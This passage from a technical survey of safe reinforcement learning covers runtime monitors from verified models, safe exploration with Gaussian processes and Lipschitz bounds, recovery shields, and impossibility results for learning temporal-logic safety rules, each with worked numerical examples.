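Some rules prescribe a manoeuvre, such as the rule that a ship meeting another must turn to the side the other crew expects. Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, study a small robot with such a rule. If an obstacle is in front and the two would come within 0.4 m of each other in the next second, the robot must turn until it faces at right angles to its route, in a direction that depends on their positions.

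This rule doesn't correspond to any region of the floor. A designer could still express it as a set of forbidden states by adding the turning rate to the state, as the product model adds the automaton's memory. But that set would have an awkward shape, and it would be hard to find a barrier function for it.

Krasowski and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a controller that already follows the rule, and testing it:

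1. They add small random changes to the controller's output and simulate $N$ runs from random starting states.
2. If all runs follow the rule, a learning agent may adjust the controller's output by amounts of the same size to reach the goal faster.
3. They test the trained agent in the same way.

As with the hundred clean crossings of the wet cell, the designer's confidence depends on the number of runs without a violation. The original controller and the trained agent each completed 50 such runs, which gives 92.3% confidence ($1 - 0.95^{50}$) that the risk of a violation is at most 0.05 per run. The same confidence in a risk of at most 0.01 would take about 255 such runs.

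This result is weaker than a reachability proof. It allows up to one run in twenty to break the rule, and it applies to the simulator that produced the runs. It also does not strictly cover training, because the first test uses evenly distributed random changes, while the agent learned to choose mostly the largest changes allowed. Even those changes were tiny, at 0.002 m/s and 0.01 radians per second, and the average performance score rose only from 0.76 to 0.78.

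### Monitors that check the model

A monitor is a program that compares the running system with its model. Fulton and Platzer derive monitors from a machine-checked proof in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018). The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. A safety claim in this language has the form

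$$\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\, \text{plant})^*]\;\text{safe}$$

If the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", its state satisfies "safe" after any number of rounds in which the controller makes an allowed choice and the physics follows its equations. For the train, "ctrl" allows braking at any time and accelerating only when the distance condition holds. A person finds the invariant, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof. The result holds for all positions and speeds, without dividing them into a grid.

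A tool called ModelPlex turns the proven formula into two tests:

- The controller monitor checks whether an action is one of the choices in "ctrl".
- The model monitor checks whether the last movement agrees with the equations. For a constant acceleration $a$ over a time $t$, for example, the speed must have changed by $at$ and the position by $vt + at^2/2$.

As long as the model monitor finds no deviation, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. Fulton and Platzer prove that this keeps the agent safe during learning if the model describes the environment accurately. If the model monitor finds a deviation, they let the agent take any action, because the model no longer justifies the restriction. The shield for the water tank likewise allows every action after a leak.

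Here too, the warning can come too late. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5, the monitor detects the difference after the first control period, but a car that began to brake exactly 10 m from the obstacle will still hit it. The equations also need some tolerance, or every slightly inaccurate sensor reading will set off the monitor.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, where a car has to follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. In half of the tests, a random error moved the cars two units closer together with probability 5%:

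| Environment | Agent | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With random errors | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With random errors | Without monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented all or nearly all crashes, but the agent lost the car in front from 96% of the starting states. In a further test, the agent received a reward for returning to states where the model applied. With errors in half of all steps, this reward reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

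### Keeping several models

The method just described guarantees safety only until the system first deviates from its model. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start from several candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The agent may take only actions that are safe according to every candidate, and a program discards any candidate that an observation contradicts.

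Suppose a car's braking rate could be 3, 4 or 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car must first allow 16.7 m to stop, the distance it would need at the lowest rate. If it brakes briefly while the road ahead is clear and measures 4 m/s², it can rule out the other two candidates and allow only 12.5 m. The test poses no risk because the car has enough room to stop even at 3 m/s².

The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidates is correct. No observation can contradict that candidate, so the program never discards it, and every action the agent takes is safe according to it. A second theorem concerns an agent that tries to rule candidates out. If every state has a safe action that would expose each wrong candidate, then with probability 1 only the correct one eventually remains.

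If the brakes deliver 2.5 m/s², the first test eliminates all three candidate models. The algorithm permits an action if it is safe under every remaining model. With no models left, every action meets this condition, so the algorithm allows the car to do anything.

Fulton and Platzer provide ways to generate candidate models, which make it more likely that the set contains the true one. Each method changes the equations, the controller and the proof together. For example, one adds a disturbance term, another lets a fixed obstacle move in a circle, and a third derives linear equations from recorded data.

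In a cruise control test, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. The agent with several models had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes and earned more reward than the 2018 agent, which crashed 204 times. For this test, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand, a step the proofs do not cover.

### Proofs with adjustable bounds

A finite list can miss the true value of a quantity that varies continuously, such as a braking rate. Feng and colleagues instead put the unknown quantities and their bounds into the proof as symbols. In one of their examples, a train that receives the command $u$ actually accelerates at $\theta u + \varphi$, and nobody knows $\theta$ and $\varphi$ exactly. If $\theta$ is at least $\underline{\theta}$ and $\varphi$ at most $\bar{\varphi}$, then commanding full braking $B$ slows the train by at least

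$$\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$$

The proof uses this expression in place of $b$ and holds for all bounds that make the expression positive, so an expert has to complete it only once, before the train runs. With $B = 5$, $\underline{\theta} = 0.7$ and $\bar{\varphi} = 0.5$, the guaranteed braking is 3 m/s², so the train needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s. If measurements raise $\underline{\theta}$ to 0.9, the guaranteed braking rises to 4 m/s² and the train needs only 12.5 m. The framework also requires that better bounds only enlarge the safe set, so new information cannot turn a safe position into an unsafe one.

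The framework has to account for random measurement errors. The difference in acceleration between two measurements, divided by the difference in command, gives an estimate of $\theta$. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.2 m/s² and the commands differ by 5 m/s², the estimate has a standard error of about 0.057. Averaging over 100 separate pairs reduces this to 0.0057. The expert specifies which calculations the program may use to obtain bounds, and proves that each is valid. Every bound has a small probability of being wrong, and these probabilities add up over a run. Feng and colleagues let the agent learn how to allocate the total probability of error that the designer permits.

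The unknown can also be a function. In another example, it is the acceleration $f(x)$ that the slope of the track adds at position $x$. The designer knows that $f$ never exceeds $F$ and changes by at most $k$ per metre. If $B = 5$ and $F = 2$, the train is certain to slow at 3 m/s² or more when braking, so it can stop from 10 m/s within 16.7 m. If $f$ is then found to be at most 0.2 at the train's current position, and $k = 0.01$, $f$ can rise to at most 0.37 within the next 16.7 m. The train therefore slows at 4.63 m/s² or more over that distance and needs only 10.8 m to stop.

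Feng and colleagues argue that engineers can check assumptions of this kind more easily than those behind a Gaussian process. The assumptions still have to come from a source other than the train's measurements. If the track ahead gets steeper faster than $k$ allows, the calculated stopping distance can be too short even though every measurement so far was accurate.

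## Expanding a region known to be safe

The limit $k$ on how fast the track can steepen bounds how steep the track can be where the train of Feng and colleagues has not yet been. An agent can use similar assumptions to explore with much less prior knowledge than equations of motion. It starts in a small region that the designer knows to be safe, infers from its measurements which nearby states must also be safe, and goes there to measure again.

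### Safe return

Suppose a Mars rover must never tip over. It could drive gently into a crater and stand at the bottom with no risk of tipping, but the walls would be too steep to climb back out. A shield that enforces only "never tip over" would allow this, and the rover would never explore the rest of the planet. The designer can forbid craters only if they know where the craters are.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead requires that the agent be likely to be able to return. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each transition model it considers possible. It may explore only if its chance of returning afterwards, averaged over this belief, is at least a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 95% and the rover has a 90% chance under its belief of climbing back up a slope, it has to stay at the top until, for example, measurements of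 similar ground raise that chance to 97%.

To learn about a slope it has never driven on, the rover needs to know how that slope relates to ones it has driven on. Roderick and colleagues point out that Moldovan and Abbeel's agent already knows a function that computes the transition model from observable features of the states. The required probability also applies to each decision separately, so the total risk of getting stuck grows with every descent.

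To be sure of returning safely, an agent needs more than a way back in every possible environment, because it has to find that way without knowing which environment it is in. Suppose a basin has two ramps, one of which will collapse and trap the rover. If the rover doesn't know which, it has a 50% chance of getting out, even though there is a safe ramp in either case.

With more possibilities, the problem becomes hard to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that finding the best exploration policy among all those that meet the return requirement is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The difficulty appears in a small example where a robot on its way home turns left or right at each of a series of junctions. In each candidate environment, certain turns lead straight home, and all others lead to the next junction or, at the last junction, into a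 pit. Until the robot gets home, it sees the same thing in every candidate, so its plan is a fixed list of turns. To be certain of returning, it needs a list with at least one homeward turn for every candidate. Finding such a list is the satisfiability problem from logic, a standard NP-hard problem, with junctions as variables, turns as truth values and candidate environments as clauses.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore search only some of the policies that meet the requirement, so they may miss the best one. Their agent solves a large linear program at every step, which Turchetta and colleagues call demanding even for small state spaces.

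### Predicting unvisited states with a Gaussian process

Turchetta and colleagues assume that the transition model is known and deterministic, so the agent only has to learn which states are safe. Each state $s$ has an unknown safety value $r(s)$, and the agent must avoid states where this value is below a threshold $h$. It predicts the value with a Gaussian process.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any measurement, it gives each $r(s)$ a normal distribution, here with mean zero. A kernel $k(s,s')$ gives the covariance between the values at two states. A common choice is $k(s,s') = e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the states. The length scale $\ell$ determines how far from a measured state the measurement remains informative.

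After the agent has measured values $y$ at several states, its prediction for another state $s$ is a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$\mu(s) = k_s^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(s) = k(s,s) - k_s^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_s$$

Here $K$ contains the covariances among the measured states, $k_s$ contains their covariances with $s$, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise.

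Suppose $r$ is the firmness of the ground on a scale where anything below 0 is unsafe. The length scale is 4 m, and the robot has measured a firmness of exactly 1.2 where it stands:

| Distance from the measurement | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.16 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 2 m | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 3 m | 0.91 | 0.66 | −0.41 |

If the robot enters only places where the last column is at least 0, it may go as far as 2 m. The ground at 3 m is probably firm too, but the robot has to take a measurement from closer before it can go there.

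### Certifying the next cell with a Lipschitz constant

The algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, SafeMDP, also uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much $r$ can change per unit of distance. If $l(s')$ is the lower end of the confidence interval at a safe state $s'$, then $s$ is safe whenever

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

Take a row of cells one metre apart, with $h = 0$, $L = 0.5$ per metre and exact measurements. The robot starts in cell 0:

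| Robot's cell | Measured firmness | Firmness is at least 0 up to | New cells certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 m | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.8 m | 3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3.8 m | None |

Cell 4 may well be safe. If its firmness is 0.1, the robot could stand there, but from cell 3 it can infer only that the firmness is at least −0.1. Smaller steps would help, because half a metre beyond cell 3 the firmness must be at least 0.15, so the robot could go there and measure again. If it measured 0.25, cell 4 would be certified.

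SafeMDP repeats the following steps:

1. Use the Gaussian process to compute a confidence interval for the safety value of every state.
2. Find all states that the Lipschitz condition certifies.
3. Keep only those that the agent can reach in one step from its current safe region and from which it can return through certified states.
4. Among the states in the enlarged region, find those where a high measurement would certify a new state.
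5. Drive along a safe path to the most uncertain of these states and measure there.

The algorithm stops when it has no such states left, or when the remaining uncertainty about them is below a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$.

The main theorem assumes that the starting region is safe and connected, $L$ is correct, the measurement noise is bounded, and the designer knows a bound $B$ on how irregular $r$ is with respect to the kernel. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits an unsafe state and, after finitely many measurements, has found every state that an algorithm could certify step by step with measurements of accuracy $\epsilon$. Here $\delta$ is the probability that any confidence interval is ever wrong.

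The intervals have the form $\mu \pm c\,\sigma$, and the proof requires

$$c^2 = 2B + 300\, I_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

where $I_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could provide about $r$. For ten measurements and δ = 0.05, $c$ exceeds 200 even if $I_t$ is only 1. With intervals that wide, the agent could hardly move.

In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues therefore set $c^2 = 2$, so $c \approx 1.4$. If the Gaussian process is correct, a transition that barely passes this test has about an 8% chance of being below the threshold. They chose this value with the safety of each separate measurement in mind, not that of the whole run. They also certify states as safe directly from the intervals and use $L$ only to decide where to measure next.

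The test used a height map of 120 by 70 metres of Mars, with a hill and a crater. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, and the safety threshold was a more cautious 25°. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area within 525 measurements and attempted nothing unsafe. The other versions each lacked a part of the method:

- Without the return requirement, the rover soon got stuck.
- With the return requirement but no safety threshold, it took every cell to be reachable, crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move.
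- When it ignored which measurements could enlarge its region, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

### Learning the moves instead of the dangers

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption of a known transition model. The agent needs no safety values either, because a state counts as safe if the agent can get back from it to the starting region. Transitions still have to be deterministic, and the designer must know two Lipschitz constants, $L_s$ and $L_a$. If the agent takes the same action in two states, the distance between the resulting states is at most $L_s$ times the distance between the original ones. Similarly, $L_a$ limits the effect of changing the action.

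Suppose the agent has seen action $a'$ lead from $s'$ to $s''$. Then action $a$ in state $s$ must lead to a state within

$$L_s\,d(s,s') + L_a\,d(a,a')$$

of $s''$. Every observed transition gives such a ball of possible outcomes, and the true outcome lies where all the balls overlap. The algorithm adds a state to the safe region if some action there has all its possible outcomes inside the region, and repeats this until nothing changes. The computation for the water tank started with all non-violating states and removed the losing ones, while this one starts small and adds states.

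In one test environment, a robot jumps left or right along a line by up to 12 units. The ground is dry between −3 and 3. Further out, mud shortens the jumps, and from 9 outwards the robot can't move at all. For this environment, $L_s = 3$ is a valid constant.

Suppose the robot has jumped 3 units left from position 3 and landed at 0. From position $3 + x$, the same jump must land within $3x$ of 0. For $x$ up to 1, the landing point is inside the starting region from −3 to 3, so every position up to 4 is safe, although the robot has never been there. If the robot has also jumped 3 units right from −3 and landed at 0, the safe region now runs from −4 to 4. Repeating the calculation with this larger target shows that positions up to 4.33 are safe, and further repetitions approach 4.5. To expand the region further, the robot has to try new jumps near the edge.

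Unlike SafeMDP's guarantee, this one has no failure probability. If the constants are valid and the transitions are deterministic, the agent can always return. But the definition of safety requires only that the agent can return, so a puddle of acid that damages the robot without stopping it counts as safe.

Bıyık and colleagues' agent chooses the jump that should reduce total uncertainty about all transitions the most per step. An agent that maximised the immediate growth of its region did well at first and then got stuck. In a second environment, with hills instead of mud, it stayed near one edge of its region from the 220th action until the test ended at the 2,000th. An agent that took random actions reached an unsafe state after a few jumps in the mud, but never did on the hills, because its jumps there were short and the slopes carried it back towards the centre.

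### When the world is less smooth than assumed

Bıyık and colleagues note that Lipschitz constants that are too large are still valid and only make exploration less efficient. Constants that are too small invalidate the guarantee. In the mud example, the positions that the two mirror-image jumps certify depend on $L_s$ as follows:

| Assumed $L_s$ | Certified after one round | After three rounds | Limit |
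|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 18 |

With $L_s = 1.2$, the algorithm certifies positions beyond 9 without another jump, and a robot that lands there can never leave. With a constant of 6, the robot stays safe but has to explore in smaller steps. On a grid of fixed cells, too large a constant can prevent exploration altogether. If the designer in the firmness example had assumed $L = 1.5$ per metre instead of 0.5, the robot could certify only the next 0.8 m from a firmness of 1.2, and it could never leave its first cell.

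A length scale that is too long has a similar effect in a Gaussian process. In the firmness example, the model with $\ell = 4$ m gives a 1.2% probability of unsafe ground 2 m away. If the correct length scale is 2 m, the probability given the same measurement is 18%. The robot's interval is then too narrow, and its calculation contains no sign of the error.

Measurements can disprove a Lipschitz constant $L$ but cannot confirm it. Two measured values disprove it if they differ by more than $L$ times the distance between their locations, but the robot obtains the second value by going to a place that the wrong constant certified as safe. Estimating smoothness from data has the same problem, because a robot that starts on a plain collects data about the plain. Its estimate can fit every measurement and still fail at the edge of a cliff, where no finite constant is valid.

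In the Mars experiment, Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the length scale and the other parameters to get both safety and useful exploration. They attribute this to the map's one-metre resolution and expect a finer map to allow more cautious settings. To tune such parameters for unknown ground, a designer has to know how rough similar ground usually is.

### Practising on analogous states

Distance is not always a reliable measure of how similar two places are, so Roderick and colleagues use analogies instead. For example, a tightrope walker can practise on a low wire because a step there has the same effects as a step on the high one, apart from the consequences of a fall.

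The designer supplies a function that matches the outcomes of an action in one state with those of an action in another. For example, "one cell to the left" in an open yard corresponds to "into the pit" next to the pit. The designer also supplies a number $\Delta$ that limits the difference between the two transition distributions:

$$\sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - P(\text{match}(s') \mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\big| \le \Delta$$

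This works when transitions are random, a case that Turchetta and colleagues and Bıyık and colleagues exclude. Ruling out a bad outcome completely requires a known minimum transition probability $p_{\min}$, as it does with robust shields.

Suppose $p_{\min} = 0.04$ and $\Delta = 0.01$. A robot drives north in the yard until it knows each outcome's probability to within 0.01, and it never slides left during these drives. The probability of sliding left is then at most 0.01 in the yard and at most 0.02 next to the pit. Since 0.02 is below $p_{\min}$, the slide must be impossible, and the robot may drive north past the pit for the first time. If slides actually happen once in a hundred drives, $p_{\min}$ was wrong, and the robot will treat a real danger as impossible.

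For an action at the edge of the safe region, the agent has to establish a complete way back. Roderick and colleagues assume that for every state and action on some way back, there is an analogous pair inside the current region with $\Delta \le p_{\min}/4$. This is a strong assumption, and they argue that they need it for the second of the following two guarantees. With probability at least $1-\delta$:

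- The agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs.
- In all but a limited number of steps, its expected future reward is within $\epsilon$ of what the best safe policy would earn. The limit is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and a few other quantities.

The guarantees of SafeMDP and of Bıyık and colleagues cover safety and exploration, but not reward. To find a good policy without exploring everything, Roderick and colleagues' agent first computes the best policy under the most favourable transition model that its data allows. The agent follows this policy if it can show that the policy is safe. Otherwise, it tries actions in the safe region that are analogous to the doubtful parts of the policy's route.

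The upper bound on the number of suboptimal steps is very high. For a problem with 100 states, γ = 0.9 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives roughly 450 million trials of each action in each state, up to a constant factor. Roderick and colleagues say they did not try to make the bound tight, and they used more practical settings in their experiments.

They tested the agent on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells, and on a platform game in which a bad jump can make a later fall inevitable. Their agent and the other safe versions never reached an unsafe state. Three ordinary exploration methods, which also had access to the analogies, reached the following average numbers:

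| Method | Unsafe states, islands | Unsafe states, platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE, which follows the most favourable model that fits the data | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 915 | 768 |

The ordinary methods used the analogies to learn faster, but nothing stopped them from trying a dangerous action.

### Temporal logic tasks and safe padding

If the specification is in temporal logic, an agent has to check its way back in the product model. Suppose a robot may spend at most two consecutive steps on a bomb, and the only way home crosses three bomb cells in a row. The robot can physically get home, but it would violate the rule on the way, so a return check that uses only the map would wrongly accept this route.

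Many temporal logic tasks also contain a liveness part, which a shield cannot enforce. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) turn the task into a reward and handle safety during training separately. They translate the LTL formula into an automaton with one or more accepting sets, and a run must visit each set infinitely often. The agent earns a reward for reaching a set it has not yet visited in the current round. If the task is to keep visiting both a charger and a loading dock, a robot that has just been to the charger earns its next reward only at the dock, so it gains nothing by staying at the charger.

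As with the violating state for the bomb rule, the automaton also shows in advance which labels would make the task impossible.

During training, the agent stays within what Hasanbeig and colleagues call a safe padding, a set of states and actions around its current position that it expects to be safe. They compare the agent to a student helicopter pilot, who lifts off slightly, lands again, and gradually hovers for longer. The agent starts with limited knowledge of its own dynamics and perceives only locally what is unsafe. As its observations reduce its uncertainty about the dynamics, it can accept more actions. Unlike the agents of Alshiekh and colleagues, it doesn't need a model of the whole environment in advance.

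What the agent can infer about unvisited states depends on how far it can see and how well it can predict its own movements. A car that may need 16.7 m to stop must recognise an obstacle from further away than that. If it can see only 10 m ahead, all the visible road can look safe when a crash is already unavoidable.

Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that learning converges and that the resulting policy satisfies the task with the highest possible probability. Both results hold in the limit, so they do not bound the number of violations during learning. The padding can also restrict what the agent learns, just as a student pilot must at first avoid a trained pilot's riskier manoeuvres, so it has to grow for the agent to discover the best policy.

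### Backup policies with learned dynamics

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts from a region in which a backup policy is known to be safe. It uses Gaussian processes to predict how each continuous state variable will change in the next step. This learned model replaces the fixed equations and disturbance bound of a reachability analysis, but the designer still has to know the range of the disturbances and the variance of the sensor noise.

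The backup policy is a linear controller that steers the system towards a point where it can rest. It comes with an invariant set, which the system never leaves while the backup policy is in control. When the learning agent proposes an action, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the state after the proposed action, and then after each of up to $N$ steps of the backup policy. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that represents the likely states.
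2. It checks that every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and that the last one lies in the invariant set.
3. If both checks succeed, the agent may act. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

The agent can therefore leave the invariant set as long as it can get back. For example, a cart balancing a pole may let the pole lean further than the invariant set allows if the backup policy can still return the system to the set.

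As in RECREG, the safety theorem keeps the total risk within ε by limiting the risk of each step. It assumes that the system starts in the invariant set, where the backup policy carries no risk, so its proof does not have the gap found in RECREG's.

A second theorem connects this result to the learned model. It shows that the risk limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the true dynamics and the backup policy are Lipschitz continuous, the predicted distributions are close enough to normal, and the Gaussian processes' errors stay within their stated bounds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

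The ellipsoids seem too small for this claim. Goodall and Belardinelli choose the radius, in standard deviations, from the normal distribution of a single variable, which gives 3.72 for a risk of 0.0001. The pole-balancing task has four state variables, so an ellipsoid of this size leaves out about 0.8% of a normal distribution instead of 0.01%. The check limits the risk to 0.0001 for a single straight boundary at a single step, but the safe region has several boundaries and the prediction covers many steps, so the risk of a failed recovery can be several times larger. A designer can correct this by using larger ellipsoids, which make the shield stricter.

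The normality assumption also held only partly. In the basic obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of the 21 predicted steps failed at least one statistical test for normality. Each test used 5,000 samples and could detect small deviations, so a failed test doesn't imply a large error. But a limit of one in ten thousand depends on the extreme tails of the distribution, where small deviations matter most.

The backup policy and its invariant set also encode prior knowledge about the transitions. For a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup policy from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for doing so, but the shield overrode the agent at every step.

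At the end of training, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1.000 in all ten environments, averaged over five runs. Of two methods that limit expected cost, Constrained Policy Optimization scored between 0.900 and 1.000, while PPO-Lagrangian reached 1.000 in only one environment and fell to zero in four. Two older shields also reached 1.000 everywhere, but they used the exact dynamics, and Goodall and Belardinelli ran them without disturbances or sensor noise.

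These figures exclude violations earlier in training. The algorithm starts with data from random actions, and Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations while the Gaussian processes were still poorly calibrated, but do not say how many. The theorem assumes good calibration from the outset and does not establish how much data the agent needs to achieve it.

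## What cannot be guaranteed without transition knowledge

For some rules, no amount of data that a designer fixes in advance is enough, even if the agent may break the rule any number of times while it learns. The argument with the environments $M_1$ and $M_2$ was about harm during exploration. Learning theorists have also proved limits on what an agent can have learned by the time it stops learning, and these apply even in a simulator, where a fall does no damage.

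### A leak of zero and a leak of almost zero

Suppose the robot stands on a ledge above the pit, and the rule is $\mathbf{G}\neg\text{pit}$. If standing still never makes it fall, it is safe forever. If there is a leak, meaning a small probability of falling at every step, the robot is certain to fall eventually:

| Leak per step | Falls within 1,000 steps | Falls within a million steps | Ever falls | Clean steps that rule out this leak with 95% confidence |
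|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 63% | 100% | 3 million |
| 0.001 | 63% | 100% | 100% | 3,000 |

If the robot has any fixed chance of falling at each step (a leak), however small, the probability that it eventually falls is 1; with no leak, it is 0. After 3,000 steps without a fall, an engineer can rule out a leak of 0.001 with 95% confidence. But a robot with a leak of 0.0001 would get through 3,000 steps 74% of the time, so the same test can't rule that leak out. Longer tests can rule out smaller leaks, but no finite test can rule out every leak above zero.

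A tiny error in a model can also change which policy is best. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that works like this. On the real ledge, standing still is always safe and jumping is always fatal. The estimated model is off by 0.001 in both cases, so in the model standing still causes a fall with probability 0.001 per step, and a jump lands on permanently safe ground with probability 0.001. A robot that keeps standing still in this model is certain to fall eventually, so the best policy is to jump immediately for a 0.1% chance of safety. In reality, that policy always fails. An error a thousand times smaller would lead to the same policy.

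A policy's discounted reward changes only gradually as the transition probabilities change. If the robot earns 1 for every step outside the pit and γ = 0.99, standing still is worth 100 without a leak and 91 with a leak of 0.001, and the value approaches 100 as the leak shrinks. Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if the best policy in a sufficiently accurate model is always nearly the best in reality. Discounted rewards are robust, but safety rules without a time limit are not.

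### Why no sample size is enough

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, determine which LTL formulas a learner can learn to satisfy with a limited number of samples. They use the PAC ("probably approximately correct") standard from learning theory. The designer chooses an accuracy $\epsilon$ and a confidence $1-\alpha$, and the learner must return, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may grow polynomially with $1/\epsilon$, $1/\alpha$ and the numbers of states and actions, but it may not depend on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. The learner may try any action in any state, in any order.

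According to the theorem, this is possible only for finitary formulas. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Recharge within 100 steps" is finitary, but neither $\mathbf{F}\,\text{charger}$ nor $\mathbf{G}\neg\text{pit}$ is.

The proof uses a robot in a room with two levers. The robot has to reach a charger and avoid a pit, and it can't leave either one. Pulling a lever usually does nothing, but with probability $p$, one lever sends the robot to the charger and the other sends it to the pit. Two possible environments differ only in which lever leads to the charger.

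1. A pull that does nothing gives no information about which environment the robot is in. With $N$ samples, the probability that the learner sees nothing else is at least $(1-p)^N$.
2. In that case, the learner chooses its policy in the same way in both environments. Whatever policy it chooses, some pull eventually moves the robot, and that pull leads to the charger in exactly one of the two environments. The policy's success probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1, although the best policy in each succeeds with certainty.
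3. So no policy is close to the best in both. In at least one environment, a learner that has seen nothing happen fails at least half the time.
4. To keep the overall probability of failure at or below $\alpha$, the learner needs $\frac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \alpha$, which means

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\alpha)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For α = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if $p$ is 0.001 and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no sample size works for every environment.

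Yang and colleagues extend the proof to all other formulas that are not finitary. Each of these formulas has a pattern of labels that satisfies it if repeated forever but can lead to a violation if the repetition stops, however late (or the reverse). For $\mathbf{G}\neg\text{pit}$, the pattern is a single step outside the pit. With suitable state labels, satisfying the formula is then equivalent to finding the right lever.

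Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for safety rules. Their result allows the limit on the learner's mistakes to be any function of the accuracy, the confidence and the sizes of the environment and the formula, not just a polynomial. In their proof, the learner chooses between two places, one of which has a leak. If someone claims that an algorithm will, with 90% confidence, output at most a million bad policies before it settles on good ones, a leak probability of one in 20 million is small enough to refute the claim.

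Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms on the lever problem, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The smaller $p$ was, the more samples the algorithms needed to return a nearly optimal policy in 90% of runs. A user who doesn't know $p$ cannot tell how many samples are needed to reach that rate.

The theorem is about the worst case, so a learner may still do well in most environments. A designer can also settle for an algorithm that reports the accuracy it has reached when its time runs out. Yang and colleagues cite one for "eventually" goals, but point out that the reported error can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

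### Translating a rule into rewards

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise rewards, so many researchers translate the formula into a reward function and hand it to a standard algorithm. This does not avoid the problem with small leaks. Suppose a robot has to choose one of two rooms, and earns 1 for every step outside the pit:

| Room | Probability of never falling | Return with γ = 0.99 | Return with γ = 0.99999 |
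|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10% chance of a fall on entering, then safe forever | 0.9 | 90 | 90,000 |
| B, with a leak of 0.0001 | 0 | 99 | 9,100 |
| B, with a leak of 0.0000001 | 0 | 100 | 99,000 |

With γ = 0.99, the agent gets a higher return in room B, where it is certain to fall. The larger discount factor corrects this for the leak of 0.0001 but not for the smaller leak. Alur and colleagues prove that for every choice of rewards and discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which the policy with the highest return is not the one most likely to satisfy the rule. This holds even if the rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far.

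The rule can be translated exactly into rewards if the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards. Over an infinite run, the average is 1 if the agent never violates the rule and 0 if it ever does, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the rule. But the expected average also jumps at a leak of zero, as that probability does, and the learner still cannot determine how many samples it needs.

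Rules about repetition, such as $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\text{charger}$, are harder to translate, even into average rewards. A robot that keeps recharging forever, but very rarely, satisfies the rule. Yet its average reward can be lower than that of a robot that usually recharges often but has a small chance of never recharging. Alur and colleagues show that no reward scheme based on the labels alone works in every environment, and leave open whether one that also uses the list of states and actions can. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) pursues a translation that may use the states and actions but not the transition probabilities.

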